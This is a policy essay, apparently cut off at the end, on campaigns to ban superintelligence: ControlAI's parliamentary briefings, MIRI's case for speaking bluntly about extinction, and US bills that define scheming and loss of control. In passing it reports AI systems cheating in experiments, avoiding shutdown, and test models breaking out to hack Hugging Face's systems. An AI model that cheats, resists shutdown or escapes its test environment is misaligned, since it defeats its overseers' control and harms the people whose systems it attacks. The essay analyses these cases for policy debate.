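García Martínez found the first ten supporters by far the hardest to win, because she had no names of other parliamentarians to show. From ten to about 40 or 50, each new supporter took roughly the same work. After that, support spread from member to member and meetings became easier to arrange. She had opened her briefings with the names of scientists and company heads because members trusted them more than a stranger. The names of supporting members seem to have worked in much the same way.

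Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. Since then, she has tried to mention next steps early in the briefing. A backbencher can't sign a treaty, but can ask a minister a question, speak in a debate or write an article.

In December 2025 MPs called in debates and newspaper articles for a prohibition on superintelligence for the foreseeable future, and brought up extinction in committee meetings. In January 2026 peers discussed superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium. Peers repeatedly asked ministers about the government's plans, including whether it would consider a prohibition. Miotti credits ControlAI's work with bringing about both debates. García Martínez is more cautious and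 says outside events, such as the spread of deepfakes and the speed of AI development, also contributed.

By March 2026 a supporter of the campaign had proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The passage that Miotti quotes warns that superintelligent systems could endanger national security by themselves, "escape human oversight" and destabilise relations between countries, but it doesn't mention extinction. Parliament normally allows amendments only on subjects that a bill already covers, and national security was much closer than extinction to the subject of this one. The campaign had refused to drop the word "extinction" from its own statement, yet it supported legal text that left the word out and kept the claim about control, in language that the security minister's officials would recognise.

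The Labour MP Alex Sobel went further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, but few such bills pass without the government's help.

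Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. ControlAI published the letter, whose signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, and to build a "coalition of the willing" against what they called a threat to national and international security. Fewer people signed the letter than had supported the earlier statement, but its requests went much further.

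The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a digest of the *Guardian*'s report, adds that the government was exploring future interventions. The bill's second reading, the first chance for MPs to debate it in full, was set for 13 November. After two years, ControlAI had got its subject into debates, questions and a bill, but the government had not agreed to its main request.

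Miotti did not soften that request in response. In a TIME article later that month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

### The United States and Canada

ControlAI began working in Washington in mid-2025. Its page about the American campaign lists more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, led by Connor Leahy. There it argues openly for a worldwide prohibition, the kind of request that Jason Green-Lowe found produced blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. ControlAI's figure does not show whether such requests are now better received, because it counts meetings rather than members who agreed. It also combines members with staff, who matter in different ways. Some members did come to favour a ban. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push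 to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in both countries had bills to that effect by September 2026. However, other groups were also pressing Congress for a ban, so it is unclear how much ControlAI's briefings contributed.

The group has also tried to reach voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that donors to AI safety had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on persuading elite institutions, and that advocates were now turning to online video. Miotti told the newspaper that the public had a "massive awareness gap". By January 2026 ControlAI had worked with content creators on 14 videos, and more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages, or about five each. Some people will therefore act on a warning of extinction, though Social Change Lab's trial suggests that more would act on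 something else.

ControlAI does not support moratoriums on AI data centres, because they do nothing about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The LessWrong post on Social Change Lab's trial recommends nearly the reverse. It counts over 800 American community groups organising against data centres over water, electricity bills and noise, and describes them as possible allies for stronger AI laws. ControlAI gives up those allies for a message it can repeat unchanged to any office. It can tell a legislator who wants more data centres that they can still support a ban on superintelligence, which a campaigner who has promised neighbours to stop a data centre can't easily do. But the 2025 vote against a federal ban on state AI laws showed how much a mixed alliance can achieve, and a group that insists on its own reason for acting may have to stay out of such fights.

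ControlAI had one employee in Canada and one in Germany. According to Miotti, in early 2026 they raised the number of lawmakers briefed in the two countries from about 50 to more than 100 within two months. He also says ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included Miotti, Leahy, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and David Krueger, who explained misalignment without using the word.

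## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for blunt speech

ControlAI kept the word "extinction" because experts had used it and its staff believed them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the stronger claim that advocates who state their worst fear plainly persuade officials better than those who describe a milder one. He made this argument in the summer of 2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. That September he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), whose title states their view of superintelligence. Soares asks readers of the essay to preorder the book, so he had a reason to present its reception favorably, though he also reports who turned him down.

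### Why a small request can look suspicious

Soares calls it "fishy" to say that AI will kill everyone and then propose a bill about annual reports, because the request looks far too small for the danger. In his view, a politician may decide that the advocates don't believe their own warning, or that they have another motive, such as protecting large companies from new competitors.

An advocate who fears superintelligence but talks about terrorists runs a similar risk. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* (Soares, 2025), written for the book's website, argues that people make a poor case for causes they consider secondary, because whatever makes the issue secondary to them also leaves gaps in their argument. A listener who notices the gaps may conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something.

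The same page gives two reasons that don't depend on how listeners react. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to stop a company from building superintelligence, and there may be too little time to lead officials gradually from familiar dangers to superintelligence. Soares had watched friends in policy work warn about AI-assisted bioterrorists for years, and as far as he could tell, they had achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence. He admits that he and Yudkowsky are not experts in politics.

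Soares's argument about suspicion is plausible, but it is a better case for stating the belief than for refusing to make small requests. One reader compared AI advocates to climate activists, who may want to end most carbon emissions and still support subsidies for solar power. Few people take this as a sign that the activists doubt climate change, because the activists say openly what they would prefer. Suspicion is more likely when someone hides the larger aim. When Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others wrote in support of SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill in California, they called it "an important and reasonable first step" (Bengio and Hinton, 2024), which at least let legislators know that they wanted more.

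### A dinner and seven national security professionals

Soares's favourite anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests, who were worried about AI, to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI systems might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared self-improving AI and "superintelligence wiping us completely off the map", and thought this could start in as little as three years.

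The guests had clearly misjudged him. But he is one unnamed official, and he had chosen to dine with people who worry about AI. Some of Soares's acquaintances suspected that such officials were only telling their supporters what they wanted to hear. Soares says he can't share all the details of these dinners, so outsiders can't judge whether that is true.

He could share the responses to advance copies of the book. He recalls approaching only seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time, which may have been a polite refusal. Fiona Hill, a former senior director on the National Security Council, was one of the five and called the book "an eloquent and urgent plea". The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He was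 sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but acknowledged that his scepticism might be "a failure of imagination" and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

Six useful replies out of seven is a high rate, and these people knew from the title what they were endorsing. But most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, some of whom praised the book in private. Celebrities who received an unsolicited email, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, mostly didn't reply. All six of the national security professionals quoted on the book's website had left the government posts that made their names impressive. The people who agreed were mostly those with little to lose, and cautious advocates had never denied that a retired official could speak freely.

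LessWrong's moderators featured *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, but the moderator who explained the choice found its argument "only moderately convincing" because it relied so heavily on endorsements MIRI had sought. The moderator wanted research on which kinds of rhetoric work with which audiences.

One commenter described spending about a year at PauseAI trying to recruit people through complaints about AI other than extinction. A Facebook group of some 80,000 artists opposed to AI-generated images shared PauseAI's material, and nobody responded. The commenter now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does. Social Change Lab's trial with British adults found the opposite, and it is better evidence about the public because it compared several messages directly. The artists may have wanted help with copyright and seen little reason to join a group with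 another purpose.

### Two explanations for one veto

Soares had advised friends who helped draft SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to include stronger rules. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, one of the drafters told Soares that the veto proved his advice wrong. The drafter thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law.

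Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would put the United States behind China, and that JD Vance had said it would protect established technology companies from newcomers. Both spoke of AI as an ordinary young industry, and Soares inferred that politicians had not understood that the bill was about extinction.

The veto fits either account, as Soares acknowledged. The drafter was comparing the bill with a weaker one and Soares was comparing it with a blunter one, but Newsom had rejected only the actual bill. Separating the two explanations would require the following kinds of evidence.

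| Evidence | If the bill was too controversial | If its purpose was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What opponents thought the bill was for | They knew about the fear of extinction and objected anyway | They took it for ordinary regulation of an industry |
| A weaker bill in similar language | More likely to become law | No clearer, so no more persuasive |
| The same requirements with extinction in the first sentence | Loses support | Gains support from people who had missed the point |

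The evidence about opponents is mixed. In 2024, the 228 signatories of *Open Letter* (Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues) asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying it would "stifle open-source AI development" and harm small businesses, which is the reaction Soares describes. But other opponents dismissed the bill's concerns as science fiction, so they almost certainly knew what some of its supporters feared. Staff of an Assembly committee had also quoted a warning of "human extinction" in their analysis for members. Even Cruz and Vance may have understood the warning but not believed it, which would explain why they talked about China and competition instead.

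SB 53 is the closest thing to a test of whether a weaker bill is more likely to become law. It required much less of companies than SB 1047 had, and Newsom signed it three months after Soares's essay appeared. This supports the case for drafting a weaker bill, though Anthropic's endorsement and the report of a working group that Newsom had set up also helped SB 53.

In theory, an advocacy group could test blunter wording at little expense by writing two summaries of the same bill, one of which mentions extinction in its first sentence, and giving each legislative aide one of them at random. It could then ask the aides what the bill was for and whether they would advise voting for it. Their answers would be a poor guide to what a governor does under pressure, but they would be better evidence than either side has now.

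Wording may also have mattered very little. Drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (Alexander, 2024) that it passed its final votes by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. A poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. These margins are awkward for the drafter, because a bill that was too controversial should have had more trouble before it reached the governor. Alexander suspected that Newsom vetoed the bill to oblige wealthy allies such as Ron Conway, an investor who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. Alexander was partly guessing and was writing for the losing side, but if he was right, neither a milder nor a blunter text would have changed much.

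Soares and the drafter may also have wanted different things from the bill. In the comments, Soares recalled saying at the time that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good for public debate, though he warned that hindsight might be distorting his memory. He thought the actual bill had been somewhere between useless and harmful to that debate, because it implied that annual safety reports could more or less solve the problem. This undersells SB 1047, which would also have barred companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. One commenter asked which opponents a stronger bill could have won over, since the AI companies and investors would have fought it even harder. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill that was openly about extinction, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. A drafter who mainly wanted to get a law passed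 could agree with all this and still have good reason to ignore his advice.

### Advocates who sincerely believe less

Several commenters did not share Soares's beliefs, though he sometimes writes as if everyone who fears AI holds them and only some dare to say so. The first person to reply to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* rejected the claim in the book's title. This commenter agreed that people should speak without shame, but suggested that many could honestly say only that the risk of extinction was real and that society should do more about it.

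Another commenter, writing "from the 25% perspective", said they could not honestly tell an official that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". They thought a movement to stop it could easily make matters worse, and compared it to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without controlling what replaced it. Someone else replied that many people with this perspective do wish development would stop, but are so afraid of endorsing a harmful way of stopping it that outsiders hear only that it should continue. The first commenter admitted making this mistake.

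People with moderate beliefs can pass Soares's test, because it depends on what the speaker thinks. He asks whether advocates have "straightforwardly named the key issue" and conveyed how bad they think it is, which is close to what Akash Wasil calls directness. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence fails the test if they tell an official that nobody wants AI to help terrorists, but a biosecurity specialist who mainly fears terrorists could say the same thing and pass. Readers therefore can't tell from a cautious sentence alone whether its writer was being cowardly.

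Bills are harder to judge in this way because they seldom express one person's beliefs. Soares acknowledged that SB 1047's wording might reflect what Wiener wanted, and praised him for addressing smaller dangers too. One of the bill's three sponsors, Economic Security Project Action, was a progressive group that had contributed the plan for a public computing cluster. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Alexander quotes, noted that some of the Hollywood actors who backed the bill dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe. A bill that opened with human extinction would have stated the Center for AI Safety's fears more openly, but it might have lost these allies.

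### Plain content and a polite tone

Soares uses "cowardice" to mean avoiding the real issue, and he doesn't ask anyone to be rude. He accepts that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash. In a footnote, he suggests telling a senator, "you don't have to agree with me", then stating the belief and offering to explain the reasons. Until the senator wants to hear them, the two can work together where their interests overlap. This advice is sensible, and it allows the kind of modest joint project that Soares views with suspicion elsewhere.

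The original essay had also recommended sharing concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". One commenter objected that most of these claims are not obvious to the listener. If an advocate acts as though they are, the listener may wonder whether the advocate is an ideologue or thinks the listener is stupid, and may not feel free to say "actually that's not obvious". The commenter preferred to signal which claims were harder to accept. For instance, it is easier to persuade someone that AI matters a great deal than that an AI might want to take our things.

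Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find a claim obvious. But he considered it plainly reckless that companies were trying to build superintelligence "with very little idea of what they're doing", and he thought advocates kept forgetting this while arguing about whether the risk was 25 or 90 per cent. He then reworded the essay to advise readers to remember how "straightforward and sensible and widely supported" the main points are.

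Soares still overstated the expert support for his view. He suggested asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. One reader answered that only some eminent people are worried and that listeners can spot cherry-picking. When Soares wrote that almost nobody who had studied the subject thought the danger was really small, others replied with counterexamples, including a well-known critic of Yudkowsky's arguments who had put his P(doom) at around 1 per cent. A staffer who knows of such people will trust the advocate less, even if the advocate is polite.

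Geoffrey Miller, who spoke at the National Conservatism Conference that September, wanted advocates to go further and call people who build advanced AI evil. Others in the discussion brought up Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, replied that he was open to talking with people who disagreed with him but drew the line at Nazi comparisons. Soares, who was moderating, allowed debate on whether it is cowardly to think something evil and not say so, but discouraged debate on whether AI company employees are evil. Miller's proposal shows that content and tone can be hard to separate, because a speaker who calls someone evil may be stating a sincere belief and still end the conversation.

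### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Leahy and Gabe (2023) had made a harsher version of the argument in October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley summit. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* attacked people who privately thought that all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop but publicly supported something more feasible. It argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive, and that people who did it to gain influence were "lying for personal gain". Connor Leahy later led ControlAI's briefings in Washington.

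Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe said that many people in AI safety praised these policies much more loudly than they voiced their belief that development should stop. People then repeatedly told the two writers that theirs was a minority view. Advocates who keep quiet for tactical reasons make those who speak candidly look extreme, a problem to which Soares pays less attention.

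The accusation of lying went too far. One commenter pointed out that most people would call such behaviour misleading rather than lying, and that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest in itself. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. A commenter on another copy of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* doubted that the accused held the belief they were supposedly hiding. Leahy and Gabe had written that without a stop there was "more than a 10% chance we all die", but many of their targets thought other policies could bring the risk below that. A follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, rejects the defence that leaving something out is never a lie.

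Soares kept the charge of cowardice but dropped the charge of lying for personal gain. His version is easier for advocates to accept because they can admit they were timid without also admitting they lied to benefit themselves.

### Public language and private praise

When Soares wrote his essay, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised the book were willing to endorse it publicly. He doesn't name them or say how many there were, so their praise could have meant anything from agreement to politeness. Former officials were freer to endorse it. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reports that the institute had expected few people to say publicly that they found the threat of extinction credible, and now thought it might have been too pessimistic.

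Even the drafter of SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people could respectably say. But the drafter wasn't sure the bill should have been blunter, since what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Another commenter, who had helped write a report mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance behind the scenes to the word "extinction" and even to "AGI". By 2025, they said, whole government offices took the prospect of AGI seriously.

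The commenters disagreed about the reason. One gave nearly all the credit to AI's growing abilities. Soares gave at least as much credit to experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided shutdown, and to the blunt advocates who had been showing such results to Congress. He had been meeting staffers since the summer of 2023, and says their reaction was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky.

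By September 2026, a year after the book came out, some sitting legislators were using its vocabulary. Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to "pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether", as Solender reported. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry.

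Other members expressed alarm about AI without mentioning superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI and the country's future. Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, says in his office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* that he fears "a revolution on our hands" once people in members' districts start to feel AI's effects. Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

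It is hard to say how much of this the book caused. Solender traces the alarm in Congress that month to Jacob Coxon, who had given up his shares to leave Anthropic and speak out. His warning was as blunt as the book's title, and dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. This supports Soares better than anything in his essay, because elected officials responded publicly. But Coxon had worked at a leading AI company, and he spoke two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An outside advocate who used the same words in 2023 would have had neither advantage.

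The senior Democrat who told Solender that extreme predictions damage a speaker's credibility also said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", but only on condition of anonymity. A year earlier, the members who wanted to keep their opinions private were the ones who agreed with Soares. One lawmaker is weak evidence of a change, and members of Congress ask for anonymity for many reasons.

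## Bills in Congress that name superintelligence and scheming

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in California and a year before Sanders proposed his ban on superintelligence. Advocates had spent two years replacing the forums' terms with milder ones for Congress, but the bill defines "artificial superintelligence", "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenario". Other federal bills followed in 2026, and none of them had become law by early December.

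### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme that tests the most advanced AI systems, partly in secret. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

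The bill sets no standard that a system must meet. A developer could legally release a model that had schemed in every test, as long as the developer had taken part in the programme and supplied what the department asked for. The testing is meant to give Congress evidence for later laws, so the bill suits a senator who agrees with Newsom that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same senator might be surprised that the programme must also propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

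### The definitions

A system counts as "advanced" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it, the same figure used in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and in SB 53. Researchers have proposed such thresholds because computing power is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, but it is only a rough guide to the model's danger. The Secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution that became law. Until then, the programme would not cover a developer who learned to build an equally capable model below the threshold.

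The programme would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure, the risk that an adversary will weaponise a system, and attempts at any of these. It also covers a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Hawley and Blumenthal would have officials estimate the odds of specific failures by testing particular models, whereas Chuck Schumer had asked his guests for their personal odds of doom. Testing works reasonably well for deception, because testers can count how often a model lies to them, but they have no comparable test for whether it will erode the labour market.

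The definition of "loss-of-control scenario" lists seven alternatives, and a system has to fit only one. Two are close to what people on the forums fear, namely that the system pursues goals "different from those intended" by its designers or operators, or that it subverts oversight or shutdown. But a system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions also qualifies, so the definition, read literally, covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when an operator asks for 500.

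The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the EU's code of practice both define loss of control by what people can no longer do. The senators define it by what the system did, even if an engineer could immediately switch it off. If testers counted every disobeyed instruction, nearly every model would be almost certain to produce a loss-of-control scenario, and Congress would learn very little from the figure. Testers would do better to report the seven meanings separately.

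The definition also refers to a system that acts contrary to its "programming", but a misaligned neural network may be doing what it learned in training.

The bill's definition of "scheming behavior" is closer to its source. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described scheming in a 2024 paper as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding "true capabilities and objectives". The bill uses nearly the same phrase, "hiding its true capabilities and objectives", but does not require a misaligned goal. It defines scheming as behaviour to deceive a system's designers or operators, which would include a model bluffing in a poker game against its designer. Researchers would call that deception but not scheming, because the model is doing what the designer wanted.

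Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires testers to judge what a model intends, because they can't decide whether it is hiding its true objectives without some opinion about what those objectives are. California's drafters and the experts who wrote the EU's code had avoided that question. Judging intent matters less here than it would in a criminal law, because the bill doesn't punish anyone when a model schemes. SB 53 exempts deception during tests designed to provoke it, whereas such tests are the main way to collect evidence under the Senate bill.

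To count as "artificial superintelligence", an AI must be able to work by itself for long periods towards broad objectives and match or exceed people "across most domains or tasks". It must also have the potential to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A system needs only to equal people to meet the second condition, so the bill's term is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that made the word widely known. The third condition makes danger part of the definition, as Anderljung and colleagues had done with "frontier AI" before British officials removed that element. If someone built a vastly superhuman system and proved that it could never escape control, it would not be a superintelligence under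 the bill. This hardly matters for a programme meant to look for danger, but under a ban, a company could argue that its system was safe and therefore not prohibited.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of the institute's governance team, praised the bill because it "does not pull its punches". The praise is notable because MIRI's Nate Soares finds it suspicious when people warn of extinction and then ask for reports. The bill also asks mainly for information, but it states openly what the information is for. The article criticised the bill for having no plan for superintelligence built abroad and for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. The lack of early disclosure became more important in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The bill defines deployment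 as giving outsiders access, so its ban on unauthorised release would not have applied. The Energy Department could have asked OpenAI for information about the models, but only if it had known there was a reason to ask.

### Brad Sherman's "creature"

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, developed another bill in consultation with Soares, according to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. In it, Sherman quotes the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book as a summary of the risk. The bill would fund research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how to detect and prevent ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems.

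Sherman distinguishes AI as a tool in human hands from AI as a "creature" with its own objectives. He says our ancestors were the last new level of intelligence to appear on the planet, and adds, "On balance, it didn't work out well for Neanderthals." A staffer could repeat both ideas without having read about instrumental convergence.

But Sherman also puts "self-awareness" first on the list of things to prevent. The argument about misalignment doesn't depend on self-awareness, since a system with no inner life could still pursue the wrong goal very capably. In Britain, Leticia García Martínez tries to keep her listeners from imagining a conscious machine. Sherman's version may be easier to remember, but an expert who thinks machines can't become conscious could use it to dismiss the whole bill. His statement that "virtually nothing" is being done about catastrophic risks is also too strong,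 because AI companies, the British government and independent groups all fund or carry out research on them.

Sherman asks for far less than his warning might suggest. He says the country spends trillions defending itself from China and Russia, so it should spend "a few million" defending itself from an AI system that may be more dangerous. Soares has called this kind of mismatch between warning and request fishy, yet he advised on the bill. Sherman explains the modest request by pointing out that the six-month pause Elon Musk and others called for in 2023 never happened, and he doesn't expect any future pause either.

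### Weighing probability and magnitude

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. It came out of their much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's promise that the FRONTIER Act would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and give developers "clear rules of the road".

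The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, including the thresholds for deaths and damage. Unlike SB 53, it requires developers to reduce the risk until a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. Human extinction would therefore count for far more than an accident that killed 51 people, whereas SB 53 treats the two alike.

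Forum writers have argued this way for years, multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. Suppose a model would bring $1 trillion of benefits, and the only danger is that it kills all 335 million Americans. At the Department of Transportation's figure of about $13 million a life, the loss would be about $4.4 quadrillion, so the benefits outweigh the risk only if its probability is below about 1 in 4,400. An assessor who shared Andrew Ng's view of the danger would approve the model, and one who shared Evan Hubinger's would not. The bill doesn't prescribe any part of this calculation, including the value of a life, but whoever applies the test has to settle on a probability.

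For the largest developers, private assessors would do that job. The bill calls them independent verification organizations. They would propose their own methods to the Commerce Department, which would license the assessors and could revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky. Obernolte's bill requires these licences for assessors, although he had called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path".

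The test sets no upper limit on the risk, so a large enough benefit could justify a high chance of catastrophe. The definition also doesn't specify who must receive the benefits, so a company's customers might gain while everyone else bore the risk.

The federal bill is stricter about incidents than California's law. It treats "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and does the same for the unauthorised removal of a model's weights. A model copying itself to a rented server would qualify. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a model that ignored one instruction had escaped control or merely malfunctioned.

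The drafters made several changes between June and July. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the July text added a requirement that the harm come from a single incident and extended coverage to models that deceive their developers. The July text also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better training methods will probably produce dangerous models with less computing.

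People worried about these dangers liked much of this. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* expressed amazement that Congress had turned the core of a draft into a bill within weeks. But the June draft would have overridden many state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought that, as written, this provision made it worse than nothing.

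Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that her new version doesn't override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally sponsored it, though Trahan said she was still talking to him.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger proposals came out within days of each other. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December 2026. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November and followed it with a discussion draft. Maloy is a Utah Republican, which made theirs the only one of the three current proposals with support from both parties. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

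| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | The Energy Department | Fines for refusing to take part |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders when a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before any release |
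| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, blocking releases and limits on the pace of development |

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to addressing the forums' older fears because it covers recursive self-improvement, a danger that Akash Wasil had said little about to staffers in 2023. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that officials could, in effect, forbid fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm other people. Hashim thought its biggest problem was that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

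The sponsors described their bill in much plainer terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy wants companies to show that "they've done their homework" and outsiders to check their work. The announcement does not mention superintelligence, misalignment or extinction. By then a real break-in had happened, so the sponsors could explain the danger without a theory about machine goals.

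### How members of Congress now talk

Members' language began to change before the Hugging Face breach. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to Rep. Dave Min's office, members raised subjects ranging from sexual deepfakes to federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

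Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." His think tank had dismissed fears of AGI at Schumer's forum in 2023, but Atkinson now urged the government to "seriously fund AI safety research" because people needed to know much more about how the models work. He may have wanted better evidence to settle the argument, a goal that both sceptics and advocates can support.

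Members also disagreed at the roundtable, so a few alarmed remarks don't represent the whole subcommittee's view. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

After the breach, some senators sounded much more like people on the forums. Schiff (2026) wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He said people had been telling him about "the existential threat to humankind" for years, and he called the technology "science fiction come to life". Opponents of SB 1047 had used the term "science fiction" to dismiss such fears.

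Hawley also used the word "rogue" in a letter to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He asked 16 questions about the breach and wrote that Americans deserved to know about "incidents of AI models going rogue". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate and that Hawley called OpenAI's test and its response "reckless".

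"Going rogue" is vivid and easy to understand, but it suggests a machine that turns against its makers. Ted Lieu described the same model as meaning no harm and trying to finish its homework, which is closer to how most researchers would explain it. A member who expects a rebellious machine may look for signs of hostility and overlook an obedient one that does something terrible to complete its task. The phrase can also make the company sound like a victim of its own product, a risk Hawley avoided.

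### Advocates, incidents and stronger models

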